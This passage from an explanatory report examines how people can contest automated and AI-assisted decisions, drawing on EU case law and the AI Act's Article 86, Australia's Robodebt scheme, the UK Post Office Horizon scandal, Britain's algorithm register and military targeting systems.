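| Review | Give someone the time, information and power to reach a different result | The reviewer sees only the score that the person is disputing |
| Remedy | Reverse the decision, repair the damage and look for others with the same problem | Only the person who complained gets a correction, or it comes too late |

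CK got past the first step, since she knew about the credit assessment, but not the second. The agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that had cost her the contract. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain more. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her nothing new since losing.

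### The explanation that EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled a years-long debate among lawyers by finding that the GDPR also gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because a person who does not understand a decision cannot effectively contest it.

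However complex its system is, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

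Suppose a phone company accepts customers with 60 points. An applicant gets 30 for her payment history, 15 for her age and 10 for the two years she has spent at her address, for a total of 55. The company could tell her that a third year at the address would have added five points and got her the contract. If she has lived there for four years, she now knows which error to challenge.

An explanation of this kind can be true but misleading. If being slightly older would also have added five points, the company could mention only the address and omit age, the use of which might raise a question of discrimination. The ruling limits such omissions because the company must also make clear which personal data it used. With a large AI model, the company would have to test such changes by rerunning the decision, since the explanation the model generates may be wrong.

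An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check whether the agency was telling the truth. The Court of Justice did not require the agency to give her all this. When a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

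A company therefore cannot decide for itself that its secrets outweigh a customer's rights. But the arrangement depends on a regulator or judge who can understand the material and will act promptly. Between CK's victory in 2019 and the ruling in 2025, the payments on her phone contract would have come to about €640, and few people would go to court for that long over that sum.

Two companies do not necessarily avoid these duties by splitting a decision between them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. However, the GDPR right does not cover a decision in which a person really weighs the system's output against other evidence.

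### When Article 86 began to apply

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap by letting a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A human may have made the decision, but it must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

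The date this right began is open to argument. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian social ministry, gave it as 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act's timetable in July 2026. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, for Annex III systems, the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the Act's wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. The official reasons for the delay, published on EUR-Lex, also refer only to those three sections.

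A deployer could refuse to explain a decision by arguing that no system legally falls under Article 86 yet, because the postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. This argument has some merit, but it would leave little point in not postponing Article 86 itself. The postponed sections also contain the deployer's duty to tell people that it has used a high-risk system on them. So even if the right to an explanation already exists, a job applicant may not know that she has anything to ask about.

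A deployer could also argue that the exemption for systems already on the market extends to Article 86. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the exemption "a loophole".

Someone who gets a poor explanation, or none, can complain under Article 85 to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not require it to reverse the decision or compensate anyone. Some countries have been slow to set up these authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a limited number of member states had told the Commission whom to contact by the time the amendments passed.

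The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which campaigned for Article 86, wants the Commission to issue guidelines that connect the two rights. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that those who think they owe no explanation give reasons for their refusal within a short deadline. The person would then have something definite to attach to a complaint. The proposals are reasonable, but guidelines cannot add duties to the Act, and BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary.

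### Public bodies and their duty to give reasons

Public bodies must often give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they used a computer. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires this of EU institutions. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and courts often do too as a matter of fairness. Australians can request written reasons for many federal decisions. BEUC cites a Belgian case about police data in which the Court of Justice said people should be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court.

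A public body cannot meet such a duty if it does not understand the system it bought. The school district in Houston, Texas, scored teachers with software that analysed their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The supplier treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that this violated their right to due process. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

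Even a good explanation of one decision may not identify the earlier choice that caused the problem. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city that lets a single AI system manage traffic, electricity prices and police patrols. The system gradually directs investment to neighbourhoods that already do well and sends more police to places with more recorded crime, where they then record still more. Each decision follows from the goals officials set, so a resident who appeals one will hear that the system worked correctly. Santoro wants legislatures and city leaders to settle those goals and their limits before the system runs, and to make suppliers prove compliance before they win a contract. Residents could then hold those leaders responsible for the goals, but they would still need a way to contest individual decisions.

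### Robodebt

Two public inquiries, into Australia's Robodebt scheme and Britain's Post Office Horizon system, show what happens when challenges fail on a large scale. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic and Horizon was accounting software, so neither was modern AI. They are useful here because investigators obtained the internal documents, which outsiders rarely see for newer systems.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. The scheme divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

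Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. In the other half, she earned nothing, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. The scheme would average her annual income of A$13,000 and assume she had earned A$500 every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$175 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. She would receive a demand for A$2,275 that she did not owe.

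She would then have had to prove her innocence, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters did not include the phone number for the scheme's dedicated helpline.

The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

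The government had received warnings from the start. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had doubted in 2014 that averaging was legal. Officials told their minister that the plan would need new legislation, but the 2015 cabinet proposal said it would not. In 2018 a law firm told the department in draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

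Individual appeals did succeed. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed, which would have led to a more public hearing. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same kind of debt could not learn of the ruling and use it. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after its solicitor-general advised that the scheme was unlawful and shortly before it conceded a test case in court.

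Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and used a sealed chapter to name the people she referred for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Some of those still employed lost pay or rank, but the inquiry could not punish people who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a first settlement, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The second claim drew on evidence the royal commission had uncovered, so releasing the records directly affected what victims received.

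Official guidance for Australian agencies now covers some of these failures. The Australian Government's *Accountability* advises agencies to work out how a decision-maker will remain responsible when AI recommends an outcome, and what records to keep of that person's reasoning so that people can contest the decision. But it only says that agencies "should consider" such mechanisms, and Robodebt's officials carried on after considering the legal problem.

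### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, software made by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. The software sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Branch managers had to repay them, and by 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself was the prosecutor in about 700 of those cases.

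From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Post Office branch managers had no such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for these records before her trial in 2010. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a note from Fujitsu about a bug that made branches' accounts disagree, but the defence did not get it. A jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and she went to prison.

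In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence, including at Misra's trial, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. A few weeks later, Clarke heard that someone had given an instruction to shred the minutes of Post Office meetings about Horizon, and he advised the Post Office that it must not destroy them. Most of the convicted managers did not learn of his warning for years.

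The records came out because 555 managers sued. Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over, helped the judge find in December 2019 that bugs could cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

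The first volume of the public inquiry's report, by the retired judge Wyn Williams, appeared in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. By then, the government had paid more than £1 billion. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, lost her public honour in 2024. Police had identified seven suspects by June 2025 but charged nobody.

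In effect, the courts treated the Post Office's assurance that Horizon was reliable as proof, and left defendants to disprove it with evidence that only the Post Office held. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing this presumption of reliability. The presumption suits an AI agent even less than it suited Horizon, because the agent may act differently when given the same task twice. A fairer rule would require whoever relies on a system's output to show how often the system errs and to hand over its fault records.

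### Britain's register of algorithms

Since February 2024, British government policy has required central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, each record has a short description for general readers and a longer section on who is responsible for the tool, why the department uses it, what data it uses, how staff review its output and how people can appeal. A record can therefore help someone begin a challenge, but it describes the tool in general and cannot explain an individual decision.

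Compliance was poor at first. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by that January, though more have appeared since. In a National Audit Office survey published in March 2024, 37% of 87 government bodies said they already used AI, often for more than one purpose, but some of those uses would not need a record. Nobody outside government can calculate a compliance rate, because nobody has published a full list of the tools that should have records. New York City's hiring law has the same problem. UK departments face no fine for leaving a tool out.

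The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to pick out claims for benefit advances that may be fraudulent. In 2024 it said publicly that the tool raised no immediate concerns about discrimination. That December, documents obtained under freedom of information law by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, showed that an internal analysis had found statistically significant differences in the tool's results by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department withheld details of which groups the tool selected too often, saying that fraudsters could exploit them. Officials still decide each case, but a claimant whose payment they delay can hardly argue that the tool singled her out if she doesn't know it exists.

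### Uses that the public cannot see

The rules on notice and reasons mostly do not cover national security and defence, where a mistaken decision can kill someone. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense are exempt.

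In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli military system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without records of who approved each target and on what evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the public also has no record of what the model did there or who approved its use.

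An army can't be expected to publish its target lists. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule that would let it keep a decision record's contents secret, but not the record's existence. An entry might read: "Record 114. Decision to use an AI system in selecting targets. Approved by the head of operations on 3 March. Someone objected beforehand. Contents secret until 2046." An enemy would learn little from this entry, but a member of parliament would learn that someone had objected and could ask to read the objection in private. A court could demand the record by its number, and a gap in the numbering would show that someone had removed a record.

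Security services would object that the existence of a record can be secret. They often refuse to confirm or deny that they hold any information, because either answer could reveal whom they are watching. This is a strong argument against publishing an entry for each operation or person, but a much weaker one against publishing an entry for the decision to adopt a system, which covers thousands of later uses. If even that entry would reveal a new capability, a government could tell a parliamentary committee at once and the public after a fixed delay. That would break the proposed rule, but someone outside the military would still know what to ask for.

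Robodebt and Horizon suggest what such a rule could achieve. If a public list had shown in 2018 that the Australian government held unfinished legal advice on averaging, lawyers for the people in debt would have known to ask why nobody had finished it. But Misra knew to ask for Horizon's fault records and still went to prison without getting them. Knowing that a record exists helps a challenger only if someone independent can read it and act on it.

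In Britain, anyone who suspects that the intelligence agencies have spied on them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret files and order a remedy. People who lose usually learn only that the tribunal did not find in their favour, and may never know whether they were watched. This is a poor substitute for reasons, but the family of someone killed in an AI-assisted strike abroad can usually expect even less. They may have no way to find out that an AI system was involved, and no court that will examine the files.
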